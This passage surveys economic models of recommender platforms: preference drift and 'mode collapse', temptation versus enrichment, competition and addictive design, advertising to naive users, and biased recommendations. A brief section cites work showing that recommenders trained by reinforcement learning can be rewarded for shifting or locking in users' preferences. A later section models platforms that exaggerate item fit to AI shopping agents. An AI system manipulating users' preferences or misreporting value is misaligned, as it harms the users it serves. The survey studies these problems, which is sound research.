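So far, the user's tastes have stayed fixed while the platform tried to learn them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let each recommendation move them. They represent the user's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for an item depends on the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each item,

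new taste = old taste + η × liking × item

and the model rescales the result to length 1. The number η (eta) sets how easily the user's taste moves. People drift towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

If η is 0.2 and the platform always shows a user an item they barely like, with a liking of 0.17, the liking rises to 0.74 after ten rounds and 0.99 after twenty. The platform's total score is about 7 points lower than if it had scored a perfect 1 in every round, whether the user stays for a hundred rounds or ten thousand.

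To score well, the platform therefore only has to find something the user likes a little. Dean and Morgenstern show that it can do this by trying one item for a while and switching to a sufficiently different one if the ratings are poor. The platform learns almost nothing else about the user, whose taste changes to fit the recommendation. People who start with different tastes but get the same item end up with nearly the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

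Dean and Morgenstern then ask how a platform could leave tastes unchanged. Mixing several items can work, whereas showing only the item closest to the user's taste makes the user drift towards it. Someone whose taste lies midway between comedy and drama will stay roughly there if the platform picks each with equal probability, provided that the two aren't too far apart and that the user becomes less impressionable over time. The platform must also know the original taste, which is hard to recover when every attempt to measure it changes it. They leave open how to do this from noisy ratings.

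A platform that judges itself by ratings has no reason to mix genres. If comedy and drama each lie 30 degrees from the user's taste, alternating between them keeps the user's liking at about 0.87 per round. If the platform shows only comedy, liking starts at 0.87 and rises towards 1. A well-meaning platform would see the rising ratings and conclude that it was serving the user better.

These results show what could happen if tastes moved this way, but are not evidence that they do. Dean and Morgenstern adapted the rule from models of political polarisation. They cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, which would push tastes in the opposite direction and make repetition a poor strategy.

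### Which tastes should count

If recommendations change tastes, the user's welfare depends on which tastes we use to measure it. In the example, the item the user barely liked at first is worth 0.17 per showing by their original taste and almost 1 by their final taste. The platform has served this person badly for years if we judge by their original taste, but has found their favourite thing if we judge by their final taste.

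*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define a system's objective when the system can change people's preferences. It finds that common practice, including training recommenders with reinforcement learning, can reward a system for influencing its users or for locking their preferences in place. A user's satisfaction with the result is not enough to show that the influence was acceptable, because the user might have found the same result horrifying beforehand.

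Using the original taste avoids this problem but would count it as a loss whenever someone came to love jazz. It helps to separate tastes that people discover from tastes that recommendations create. If a listener would always have loved jazz but hadn't heard any, their later judgement is better informed and should count for more. If repeated exposure produced the taste, their later approval is weak evidence that the exposure was good for them. The platform can't distinguish these cases by seeing that a listener clicks on more jazz, because both listeners do.

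*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. A natural baseline here would be static recommendation, which also exposes people to new things but doesn't respond to each person's reactions. Such a limit would rule out the large shift in the example without anyone having to decide which taste was right. But it would also restrict changes the user welcomed, and somebody would still have to choose the baseline.

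The user-optimal policy offers a partial test. We can ask whether the user would have agreed to the recommendations at the start, if they were choosing calmly and knew where the recommendations would lead. This works for someone who wants to learn to enjoy opera, but less well for someone who cannot imagine enjoying it, because they may refuse only for lack of experience.

### Using ratings as well as clicks

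A more practical remedy for temptation is to compare ratings with clicks. People often rate things more thoughtfully than they choose them, so the difference gives information about self-control. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, that found a mismatch between the films people queued and the order in which they watched them. One of the researchers similarly kept a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs nearly four hours, for four months and returned it unwatched. They finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

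In their model, both clicks and ratings depend on an item's temptation and its enrichment, or lasting value, but ratings put more weight on enrichment. Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.25 for clicks and 0.75 for ratings, and that a film gets a click score of 4 and a rating score of 2:

- 0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 4
- 0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 2

The solution is an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 5. A film with the two scores reversed has an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 1. In practice the platform doesn't know the weights either, so the method estimates them together with the features of users and items.

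Recommending the most enriching item is not the answer, since people may ignore it and do something worse. The best policy recommends the item with the highest value of

chance of choosing it × its enrichment + chance of not choosing it × enrichment of the outside option

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of choosing a recommended lecture worth 10, a 60% chance of choosing a popular science show worth 5, and a 90% chance of choosing a cat video worth 1. If the user would otherwise gamble online, which is worth 0, the expected values of these recommendations are 1, 3 and 0.9, so the platform should recommend the science show. If the user would otherwise revise for an exam, which is worth 8, and the probabilities stay the same, the expected values are 8.2, 6.2 and 1.7. The platform should then recommend the lecture, mainly because the user will probably ignore it and go back to revising.

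Anwar and his co-authors simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items and their outside options. They compared their method with recommenders based on ratings, clicks, enrichment alone and temptation alone. Their method gave users the most enrichment in every reported scenario, including those where it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past data. The results also suggest that ratings alone are not a safe substitute for engagement. When the outside options were worse than the platform's items, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept users away from those options.

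They also tested the method with MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people, and it again did better than recommenders based on ratings or clicks. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw recommended and passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, and treated their estimates as the truth when they measured enrichment. The test shows that the method works on realistic film data if the model is right, but not that the model describes real viewers.

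A platform that adopted this method would also need to know how valuable people's outside options are on average, perhaps by asking them. Uğurel and Yabe likewise argue for measuring what a user lost by following a recommendation, and observe that few studies do so. Even with this information, the method suits films and long videos better than social media feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it and have little chance to choose.

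This remedy also conflicts with the one for niche tastes. In Besbes and his co-authors' model, the platform can test a niche item with little loss because users always pick the better of the two items on offer. Users who give in to temptation may pick the worse one. A varied selection is more likely to contain something that draws them away from a better choice, so the platform can learn more about these users only by tempting them more.

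## Competition, patience and the freedom to leave

Most of the models so far have a single platform, so users must accept its recommendations or do without. If there is a rival, users can switch, and the platform they leave can no longer earn from them or learn about them. The risk of losing users might lead a platform to use what it learns in their interest. Whether it does depends largely on how platforms compete for users, since better recommendations and more compulsive features can both hold attention.

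### How a platform learns a niche taste

Cao and colleagues study a platform that chooses between mainstream and niche content. Every user likes a mainstream item with probability c. Each user prefers one of two niches, and likes an item from that niche with probability α and an item from the other with probability 1 − α. The preferred niche is better than the mainstream, which is better than a niche picked at random.

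The platform starts with a hint about which niche suits the user and revises its belief after each response. A single like or dislike is weak evidence, since users sometimes dislike items from their favourite niche. The platform learns nothing about the user's type from mainstream items, because users of every type like them equally often. It earns the same amount from every like, so its interests differ from the user's only if one is more patient than the other.

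Patience enters through a discount rate, r, which measures how quickly a future like loses value. A platform shows its best guess at the user's niche when its belief that the guess is right exceeds a threshold:

- myopic threshold = (c + α − 1) ÷ (2α − 1)
- forward-looking threshold = (c + α − 1)(k − 1) ÷ [(2α − 1)(k − 1) + 2(α − c)]

where k = √(1 + 8rα(1 − α) ÷ (2α − 1)²). Below the threshold, the platform shows mainstream items, stops learning and never goes back to the niche.

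Cao and colleagues illustrate the model with α = 0.8 and c = 0.7. These values give the following thresholds:

| Algorithm | Shows the niche when its belief exceeds |
|---|---|
| Forward-looking, r = 1 | 64% |
| Forward-looking, r = 10 | 78% |
| Forward-looking, r = 100 | 82% |
| Myopic | 83% |

At a belief of 65%, a niche item has a 59% chance of pleasing the user, against 70% for a mainstream one. A forward-looking platform with a discount rate of 1 shows the niche item anyway. If its rate is below about 0.35, it never shows mainstream items. This doesn't require much patience. If we count time in items, a like loses 30% of its value at a rate of 0.35 when it comes one item later.

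### Why a patient monopolist experiments too much

A monopolist sets its threshold by its own discount rate, however impatient its users are. Suppose the monopolist has a discount rate of 1 and starts with a belief of 80%. The table shows the user's average chance of liking an item, with later items discounted at the user's own rate. The last column adds a rival that offers only mainstream items.

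| User's discount rate | Myopic monopolist | Forward-looking monopolist | Forward-looking platform with a mainstream rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.701 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.700 |

The myopic monopolist shows mainstream items throughout, just as a static policy would. The forward-looking one tries the niche, and about 44% of users eventually settle for good in the niche that suits them. The rest return to mainstream items after a run of disappointments. The search is worthwhile for a user as patient as the platform, but not for one whose discount rate is more than about four times the platform's, because the poor items come before the better ones.

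Learning harms these impatient users, in the sense used here, even though the platform earns money only when they like something. The aligned-interests argument fails for them because it requires the platform and the user to be equally patient.

Cao and colleagues support their focus on impatient users with industry figures. Google and Akamai found that a tenth-of-a-second delay in loading a shopping page reduces the share of visitors who buy by 7%, and Facebook reported that mobile users spend an average of 1.7 seconds on each item. These figures show that people dislike waiting and scroll quickly, but not how they weigh a poor video now against better ones next week, which is the trade-off that matters in the model.

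### What a rival changes

When there is a rival, the platform has to use the user's discount rate instead of its own. If it shows a niche item when the user would prefer a mainstream one, the user goes to the rival, and the platform gets neither a like nor any information. If it shows a mainstream item instead, it keeps about half of the user's time. But while the user still prefers the niche, the platform has no reason to show a mainstream item, because with a niche item it would get all of the user's time and have at least an even chance of pleasing them.

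The platform therefore shows the niche exactly when the user wants it. A rival that offers only mainstream items is enough to cause this. Cao and colleagues prove that two forward-looking platforms with different niche content use the same rule and together give the user the best outcome possible with the available content. Upgrading both from myopic to forward-looking algorithms therefore always benefits the user, whereas the same upgrade by a monopolist can hurt them.

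Competition can increase experimentation. Users see more niche content under competition than under monopoly if they are more patient than the platforms, and more mainstream content if they are less patient. Cao and colleagues therefore predict more mainstream recommendations in music streaming, where competition is strong, than on YouTube, which has more market power, but they do not test this prediction.

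Competing platforms may be slow to build the algorithm that would help their users. When users are very impatient, the best forward-looking algorithm hardly differs from the myopic one, so platforms gain little by developing it. A monopolist's gain does not depend on its users' patience, so it may well invest in an upgrade that makes those users worse off.

When users are more patient, platforms may instead invest more than is good for their profits. In one of the paper's simulations, two myopic platforms earn 2.99 each and two forward-looking ones earn 3.57 each, before the cost of the upgrade. A platform that upgrades alone earns 5.87 and leaves its rival with 0.97. Both will upgrade if the upgrade costs less than 2.60, but their profits rise only if it costs less than 0.58. Users gain when both upgrade, even if the platforms' profits fall.

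Cao and colleagues published the model in *Management Science* in 2024, with the same main conclusions. The model has only two types of user, and the platform learns nothing about one user from data about others. It also assumes that users don't know which niche they prefer. If they did, their decision to stay or switch would reveal their type at once.

Welfare is also measured at the user's own discount rate, which makes competition look better than it might to someone who regrets being impatient. Suppose the user in the table with a rate of 10 would, on reflection, prefer a rate of 1. At that rate, the monopolist's recommendations are worth 0.721 to them, and those of the platform with a rival are worth 0.707. Competition makes platforms serve the preferences that determine whether users switch, which may not be the preferences users endorse.

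### Experiments that benefit somebody else

Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Competing Bandits*, reach a less favourable conclusion about competition. They find that stark competition leads firms to use myopic algorithms, which leave users with low welfare. Competition is weaker when firms have some users who come regardless, which may happen because users don't choose carefully or because one firm entered the market first. This weaker competition encourages better experimentation and raises welfare.

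The difference is who benefits from an experiment. As Cao and colleagues point out, each user in the other model appears only briefly and cannot observe what happened to anyone else. A poor recommendation then hurts the current user and helps only later ones, so nobody wants to be experimented on if a rival offers a safer choice. In Cao and colleagues' model, the same user receives the poor recommendation and benefits from what it reveals, and so will tolerate as much experimentation as seems worthwhile.

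Real recommenders do both kinds of learning. A platform that tries jazz on a listener learns about that listener's taste and also about whether people with similar histories like jazz. Competition may lead platforms to do about the right amount of the first kind of learning and too little of the second.

### Users who leave for good

Users in these duopolies switch back and forth freely, so a platform that recommends an unpopular item loses only a little of their time. A platform has more to lose if one bad recommendation drives the user away for good, as in the model by Keinan and Ben-Porat. Their example of enthusiasts and sceptics shows that even then a platform can be very bold.

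In that example, enthusiasts were half of all users, but the odd genre gives more likes on average than the safe one whenever they make up more than about 21%. An enthusiast gives about 15 more likes if the platform shows the odd genre throughout rather than the safe one, while a sceptic gives about 4 fewer. When enthusiasts make up 21% of users, 72% of all users dislike the first item and never return.

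The threat of departure thus gives the platform a reason to limit how many likes it loses, but not how many users it disappoints. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that if the types differ enough in their tastes and each has a clear favourite, the best policy stops experimenting and settles on a single category after a finite number of recommendations. By then, many of the users whom the recommendations did not suit may have left.

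The model excludes what happens after users leave, though this matters a great deal for their welfare. If a rival offered the safe genre, a sceptic who left would lose little more than the time spent on one bad item. A rival can therefore protect users even when it doesn't make the first platform more careful.

Keinan and Ben-Porat's platform also earns more whenever users like more items. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and allow users to come back. Each item in their model brings some revenue and some satisfaction, and the items that bring in the most revenue may not satisfy users the most. Users who have had better experiences are more likely to stay and, if they leave, more likely to return. *Friction* is the proportion by which being away reduces a user's chance of using the platform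 at any moment. It is 0 if absent users are as likely to return as present users are to stay, and 1 if absent users never return.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how friction affects what the platform chooses. A lucrative item earns the platform 2 and a satisfying one earns it 1.5. Without friction, someone who gets lucrative items uses the platform 80% of the time, and someone who gets satisfying ones uses it 90% of the time. The platform picks one kind of item permanently and counts each moment 1% less than the one before. Visits in the table are discounted the same way.

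| Friction | Platform shows | Visits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lucrative items | 80 | 160 |
| 0.70 | Lucrative items | 56 | 111 |
| 0.71 | Satisfying items | 73 | 110 |
| 1 | Satisfying items | 9 | 14 |

When users return easily, the platform loses little by annoying them, so it shows the items that earn most. Once friction is high enough, it would lose too much by doing this, so it switches to items that satisfy users. At the switch, revenue falls slightly but visits rise by almost a third. Calvano and colleagues find the same effect in their fuller model, where more friction usually lowers revenue but can increase use.

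This complicates the idea that users are safest when they can leave and return freely. Calvano and colleagues note that an app with push notifications may face less friction than a website without them, because it can prompt users to return. By their reasoning, notifications might give the app less reason to satisfy its users. Friction can also come from a rival so addictive that users who switch to it rarely return.

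### When rivals compete by being addictive

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) study competition between platforms that choose how addictive to be. A more addictive service is worth less to users overall, but gives those who have joined a stronger reason to spend another minute on it. Users see how addictive each platform is before deciding which to join. They may join several and divide their time among them, and each platform earns money from the time it gets.

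For example, the reflective self of Kleinberg and co-authors' user might decide which apps to install, while the impulsive self decides how long to use each one.

Competition makes a platform less addictive because users who already have another service can more easily do without this one. But competition also makes the platform more addictive, because addictive features take time away from the rival.

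Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with a user who gets a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a − d)) from a platform, where a is the time spent on it and d is how addictive it is. Each unit of time costs the user 0.5. Solving the example for three amounts of available time gives these results:

| Time available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.151 |
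| 0.6 | 2 | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.307 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.307 | 0 |

With only 0.6 units of time, the user gives all of it to a single platform even if the service isn't addictive, so a monopolist gains nothing by making it addictive. When there are two platforms, each can gain by making its service addictive, because this takes some of the user's time from the other. The user ends up worse off than with one platform. If neither service were addictive, the user's welfare would be 0.218, so a second platform would benefit the user if it didn't lead both to make their services addictive.

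When the user has 1 unit of time, the monopolist can capture the spare time by making the service more addictive, until the user is only just willing to join. A rival now helps because the user could manage with only one of the platforms. In this example, competition benefits users when they have between about 0.8 and 2 units of time, and makes no difference when they have more.

Competition can hurt users even when their total time isn't short. If the first few moments on any platform are valuable enough, adding platforms eventually makes competition harmful, because users must divide the same time among more services. They would then be better off if the platforms acted together to maximise their joint profit. Limiting the time a user can spend may also help. Under a monopolist, reducing it from 1 unit to 0.69 raises the user's net benefit from 0 to 0.153, because the monopolist then has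 no reason to make the service addictive.

The result for scarce time assumes that a monopolist chooses the least addictive service when a more addictive one would earn the same. This assumption is a weak point, but Ichihashi and Kim show that the result does not need it if addictive features cost something to develop. When the cost is high enough, users do worse under competition than under joint profit maximisation, however much time they have. The platforms would then also earn more if they all agreed to limit how addictive their services could be.

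Ichihashi and Kim apply the same model to personal data. A platform that demands more data when people sign up can personalise its service better, which makes each minute more enjoyable but exposes users to privacy costs, including the risk of leaks and discrimination. When time is scarce, competing platforms demand more data than a monopolist would. This version assumes that the privacy cost always exceeds the benefit of personalisation, so it shows how competition can make harmful data collection worse without establishing that data collection is harmful.

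### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what wins attention and when the user can respond. Scarce attention alone does not explain their disagreement, because the user in Cao and colleagues' model also has a fixed amount of time and is better off when platforms compete for it.

| | Cao and colleagues | *Competing Bandits* | Ichihashi and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What wins users' time | Recommendations they value | The recommendation that looks best now | Features that lower the overall value of the service |
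| When users can choose | At every moment | When they arrive | Before joining, and then how to divide their time |
| Who benefits from experiments | The same user | Later users | No experiments in the model |
| Effect of competition | Gives users the best available outcome | Lowers welfare when competition is stark | Hurts users when time is scarce |

Ichihashi and Kim change the first row to test how much it matters. If features that hold attention also make the service better overall, competition always improves quality, however scarce users' time is. The timing of users' choices also matters. If people could join only one platform, they would choose the least addictive, and competition would eliminate addictiveness. Harm arises because people install several apps and then spend their time on whichever is most addictive.

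Which model fits best depends on the product. Someone who compares two music services and cancels the worse one is close to the user in Cao and colleagues' model. Someone with five social apps on a phone, all sending notifications, is closer to the user in Ichihashi and Kim's. Users in both models foresee what a platform will do to them, but competition protects the naive users in Banchio and colleagues' model less.

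### AI agents that compare platforms

People could resist such pulls if software chose for them. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) model AI agents that ask several platforms for a recommendation and pick one on the user's behalf. Each platform offers an item from its own catalogue and reports how well it fits the user. It cannot change the item, but it can exaggerate the fit. For example, it might claim a value of 0.8 for an item whose true value is 0.6.

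Zheng and colleagues prove that if agents take these claims at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect fit. No platform can win more users by being more modest. Since the claims are all the same, agents choose at random, and users get the average item on offer. Those who started with a good platform would have done better to stay.

Agents can instead keep a record of how much each platform has overstated its items, and subtract this amount from future claims. An agent learns an item's true value only after the user has consumed it, so it can check just one claim per choice. In the main simulations, each new observation moves the record a fifth of the way towards the latest overstatement. With these settings, the guarantee for users is roughly

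average gain over the original platform ≥ G − 13.4 × n ÷ T − 5 × δ

Here G is the gain the user would get if all claims were accurate, n is the number of platforms and T is the number of choices the agent has made. Delta (δ) is the largest amount by which any platform's overstatement to a user varies over time, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The last term means that agents can easily correct for a platform that always overstates by the same amount, say 0.3, but not for one whose overstatement changes from one item to the next. Suppose there are 16 platforms and accurate claims would bring a gain of 0.3. If overstatements vary by at most 0.02, the formula guarantees that the user is no worse off on average after about 1,070 choices. If they vary by 0.06 or more, it gives no such guarantee, however many choices the user makes.

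More platforms also mean more claims to check. Zheng and colleagues give an example with one excellent platform worth 1, the user's original platform worth c, and many others worth nothing. All of them claim to be perfect. With 32 platforms and c = 0.5, the user averages below 0.1 over the first 16 choices, whereas staying with the original platform would have given 0.5. The excellent platform was available throughout, but the user wasted most of those choices finding out that other platforms were worthless.

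The guarantee can overstate how many choices users need to come out ahead. In one simulated market, the formula required 1,465 choices, but users were ahead after 128. Zheng and colleagues also ran broader simulations with 128 users, 16 platforms and 4,096 choices per user. One market was artificial, and the other used musical instruments from Amazon, grouped by similarity into imaginary platforms. The table shows the average change in value from leaving the original platform when the platforms learn by trial and error how much to exaggerate.

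| Market | Agents without records | Agents with records | Users who lose despite records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −0.039 | +0.048 | 33% |
| Amazon products | −0.014 | −0.008 | 67% |

Keeping records helped users in both markets, even when every platform always claimed a perfect fit. But it made users better off on average than staying with their original platform only in the artificial market, where a third of them still lost. On the Amazon data, the best item across all platforms was only 0.039 better than the original platform's best item, compared with 0.178 in the artificial market. Agents in these simulations choose with some randomness, which on the Amazon data reduced users' welfare by more than the wider choice increased it. Making choices less random turned the average for Amazon products slightly positive, but the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

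The Amazon result also depends on how one measures value. The main version uses the similarity between a product's description and the user's past purchases, but that similarity was weakly or even negatively related to the ratings people gave. When Zheng and colleagues instead used a model trained on ratings, users gained on average from leaving their original platform.

Real platforms might be better at misleading agents than those in the model. A platform in the model chooses the same level of exaggeration for all users at any given time, so it cannot learn which agents are easiest to mislead and target them. To do that, it would have to learn the agent's type as well as the user's.

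## How the platform is paid: advertising, subscriptions and prices

A platform profits from knowing a user's type only if it has some way to charge for it. An advertising platform can sell access to people who respond to advertisements. A streaming service can charge more if it finds people films they like, and a shop can steer customers towards the products that earn it the most. Subscriptions create their own conflict of interest, even though they seem like an obvious solution to the problems of advertising.

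### Advertising to people who misread it

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers entertainment and can either charge users a fee or show them ads for a firm's product. The product suits only some users. An ad makes a good impression more often on those users, so it carries information, but it also makes a good impression on some of the others. Sophisticated users know how often this happens. Naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they do not realise how closely the ads are tailored to them.

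In one of the paper's examples, the product suits half of all users. An ad makes a good impression on 70% of those users and on 30% of the rest. Sophisticated users become 70% sure that the product suits them after a good impression and 30% sure after a bad one. Good and bad impressions are equally common, so their average belief stays at 50%. Naive users treat a good impression as proof, so their belief rises to 100%. After a bad impression it falls to 23%, which brings their average to about 62%.

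In this model, the amount people buy rises linearly with their belief, so ads do not increase total sales to sophisticated users. All the firm's extra profit comes from naive users, and the platform collects it as advertising revenue.

A numerical example of our own shows who loses. Half of all users are naive. Time on the platform without ads is worth 20 to each user, and doing something else is worth 19, so the platform can charge 1 for an ad-free plan. The advertised product suits half of all users and costs nothing to make. The number of units each user buys is 10 times the probability they assign to the product suiting them, minus the price. An ad makes a good impression on 60% of the people whom the product suits and 30% of the rest, but naive users think it makes a good impression on only 10% of the rest. The table shows the results per user, with losses measured against a world without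 the platform.

| Plans on offer | Platform earns | Product's price | Loss to a sophisticated user | Loss to a naive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription only | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertising only | 0.70 | 2.64 | 0.33 | 3.49 |
| Both | 1.20 | 2.64 | 0.33 | 3.49 |

Naive users on the advertising plan accept ads for 22% of their time because they think the information is worth about 3.4, when it is worth about 0.2. Sophisticated users see no ads, but they also lose, because naive users' inflated demand leads the firm to raise its price for everyone.

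If the platform could offer only one plan, it would choose the subscription here, which leaves nobody worse off than without the platform. If it can offer both a subscription and a free plan, sophisticated users pay the fee, naive users take the free plan, and both groups lose. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Sophisticated users protect naive ones when the platform must treat everyone the same way, and a menu of plans removes that protection.

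### When the platform can tell who is naive

So far the platform has not needed to know anyone's type, because users sort themselves by choosing a plan. When plans can mix fees and ads, the platform must limit the ads it shows naive users to keep them from switching to the other plan. A platform that recognises naive users does not face this limit, so it can show them more ads and charge sophisticated users more for a plan with few ads.

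The firm that sells the product can also gain from recognising which customers are naive. It then charges naive customers, who overrate the product, a higher price, which leaves them worse off. Sophisticated customers gain if the firm can recognise nearly everyone, because they no longer share a price with naive customers. If it recognises only some customers, sophisticated customers may gain or lose. Heidhues and Kőszegi found the same kind of split when phone companies learned which customers would avoid their extra charges.

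Competition does not solve the problem. A user who has a good impression of only one of two identical products will pay more for it, so the firms can keep profits they would normally lose by undercutting each other. Two rival platforms may compete their subscription fees down to zero and still profit from showing many ads to naive users, who do not leave for a platform with fewer ads because they think the ads are useful.

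Offering naive users a better plan would not help them either. The ideal policy would show them fewer ads than sophisticated users, but they would choose the plan with more ads. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a high enough tax on advertising revenue raises welfare by pushing platforms towards subscriptions. In our example, any rate above about 28% would do this.

Naive users may learn from disappointing purchases. In an extension of the model, this gives the platform a reason to show fewer ads, because each user who learns is no longer naive. But new users keep replacing old ones. The paper cites industry figures showing that only 5% to 8% of people who install an app still use it a month later.

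How much this matters depends on how many people misread ads and how badly, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate. They cite a nine-year Facebook experiment in which the typical user's dislike of ads came to less than 10% of the benefit of using the platform. They infer that the main harm may come through prices and mistaken purchases rather than annoyance. But the result is also consistent with ads doing little harm of any kind.

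### A subscription service prepares for its next negotiation

A subscription service does not need to sell its users' attention, but it may still have a financial reason to influence what they watch. If it pays suppliers a royalty for each viewing, it saves money by recommending its own programmes. Netflix avoids this by licensing content for fixed fees. After it has paid the fee and collected the subscription, it earns the same that month whatever people watch. Honest recommendations are then the most profitable, because people will pay more for a service that finds what suits them.

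Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, show that the conflict returns when the platform and a supplier must renegotiate. Viewers in their model do not know whether the platform's own content or the supplier's suits them better, but the platform does. Viewers therefore learn about their tastes from its recommendations, and this affects what they will pay in the next period.

The platform then has two reasons to mislead viewers. If more of them believe that the platform's own content suits them, the platform could manage better without the supplier, so it can negotiate a lower fee. Drugov and Jeon call this the *outside-option effect*. The second reason, the *perceived-surplus effect*, favours whichever content is better overall, because viewers who think that the better content suits them expect more from the full service and will pay more for it. Both effects favour the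 platform's own content if it is better, but they conflict if the supplier's content is better.

The balance depends on how much of the gain from a deal the platform can keep. Suppose that its own content is the better choice for 40% of viewers and the supplier's for 60%. Drugov and Jeon's formulas give these results:

| Platform's share of the gain from a deal | Viewers to whom it recommends its own content |
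|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 83% | 40% |
| 100% | 28% |

A platform that keeps half of the gain recommends its own content to everyone. Viewers then learn nothing from the recommendation, so they ignore it and watch the supplier's content, which is better on average. If the platform keeps 70%, it favours its own content less, and the recommendation is informative enough to follow, although 16% of viewers end up with the wrong content. If it keeps 100%, the recommendation is biased towards the supplier, and 12% of viewers watch the supplier's content when the platform's would suit them better.

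A moderate bias does little harm, because the platform misdirects only viewers who are almost indifferent between the two kinds of content. If the difference between a perfect fit and the worst possible one is worth 10 euros, the bias in the 70% case costs the average viewer about 26 cents.

Much of the harm from this bias falls on the platform itself. Viewers cannot see the bias but correctly guess how large it is, so they pay less for the subscription, and both the platform and the supplier earn less. The platform would like to promise honest recommendations, but viewers would have no reason to believe it.

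The platform in this model charges each viewer as much as they are willing to pay, so viewers get no surplus regardless of what it recommends. In the second period, the price it charges each viewer depends on what it recommended to them before. If a service instead charged all its subscribers the same price, some viewers would keep part of the benefit of a good match, and they would lose some of it if the recommendations became biased.

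### Recommending a product to people it does not suit

*Inflated Recommendations*, by Peitz and Sobolev, shows why a shop that earns money only when people buy may recommend a product to people it doesn't suit, even when the shop knows exactly who those people are.

Some of the shop's customers are *picky*. They value the product highly if it suits them and very little if it does not, but they cannot tell which before buying. The others are *flexible* and value it moderately in any case. The working-paper version, Peitz and Sobolev (2022), gives an example in which the product costs 75 to supply and is worth 110 to picky customers it suits, 30 to picky customers it does not suit, and 90 to flexible customers. We will treat these amounts as euros and assume that the shop has 150 customers. Ninety are flexible, and the product suits 30 of the 60 picky ones.

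With honest recommendations and a price of 90 euros, the shop sells to all the flexible customers and to the 30 picky ones whom the product suits. Those 30 would pay 110 euros, but the shop would lose the flexible customers if it raised the price. The shop can instead gain sales by also recommending the product to 10 picky customers whom it does not suit. A picky customer who gets a recommendation then has a three-in-four chance of a good match, so the product is worth 90 euros to them on average. That equals the price, so they still buy, and the shop makes 10 more sales.

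| Recommendations | Price (euros) | Sales | Shop's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 1,350 | 0 |
| Honest | 90 | 120 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Inflated | 90 | 130 | 1,950 | 0 |
| Honest, with a price for each type | 110 or 90 | 120 | 2,400 | 0 |

Under the inflated policy, the 10 customers whom the shop misleads lose 60 euros each and the 30 whom the product suits gain 20 euros each, so customers gain nothing overall. The policy is exploitative in the sense used here, because honest recommendations would leave customers 600 euros better off in total. But the shop's knowledge does not harm them on average, since they would also gain nothing without recommendations.

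The last row shows how this depends on price. If the shop could charge picky and flexible customers different prices, it would have no reason to mislead anyone, because it could charge each customer the full value of a good match. A ban on personalised prices may therefore encourage misleading recommendations, though customers in this example gain nothing with or without the ban.

A rule that required honest recommendations would give customers the 600 euros. With fewer flexible customers, however, the rule could increase waste. Suppose there were only 50, and the shop also had a less convenient outlet, where the product is worth 10 euros less to everyone. An honest shop would earn 1,200 euros by charging everyone 90, but 1,300 by charging 110 for the product with recommendations and sending flexible customers to the other outlet at 80. The inconvenience would waste 500 euros in total. Inflated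 recommendations would waste only 450, because each of the 10 mistaken sales costs 45 euros more to supply than it is worth.

In this illustration, requiring honest recommendations reduces total welfare when between 50% and 57% of customers are picky. If a separate marketplace makes the recommendations and the seller sets the price, the range widens to about 35% to 57%. The marketplace then has to leave the seller more profit to keep flexible customers on its site, so it stops keeping them at a smaller share of picky customers. Peitz and Sobolev find that even then the requirement never reduces customers' gains.

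Customers in the model break even on average because they know how often the shop inflates its recommendations. If the picky customers in the table believed every recommendation, the shop could recommend the product to all 60 of them, and they would lose an average of 20 euros each.

### Perfect matches, with most of the gain going to the platform

The streaming service and the shop both earn more by making some matches worse. Bergemann and Bonatti show that a platform can keep most of the gain from its data even when it matches everyone correctly.

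In one paper's model, sellers pay the platform a lump sum to run their advertising, and the platform decides which consumer sees which product. The paper cites estimates that such *managed campaigns* account for over 80% of digital advertising. The platform knows what each consumer would pay for each seller's products. It shows each consumer the seller they would value most, and offers better, more expensive products to those willing to pay more.

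Because the match is good, consumers expect the advertised seller to be the best one for them. Searching further would also take some effort, so they consider no other seller. A seller who refuses to pay therefore loses the platform's consumers to a rival. This lets the platform charge sellers most of the value that its matching creates.

Consumers have some protection because they can also buy from the seller's own website, so the seller's offer on the platform has to be at least as attractive. A good offer on the website therefore forces the seller to lower its prices on the platform, which gives it a reason to make the website offer worse. As a result, people who buy directly get lower-quality products. As more consumers join the platform, sellers have less to lose by worsening their website offers, and the protection weakens for everyone.

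The platform's power comes partly from what consumers do not know. If consumers on the platform already knew how much they would value each seller's products, they would see the same products at the same prices, but the platform could not charge sellers as much. If the platform also showed them what all sellers offer on their own websites, sellers would have to compete and prices would fall.
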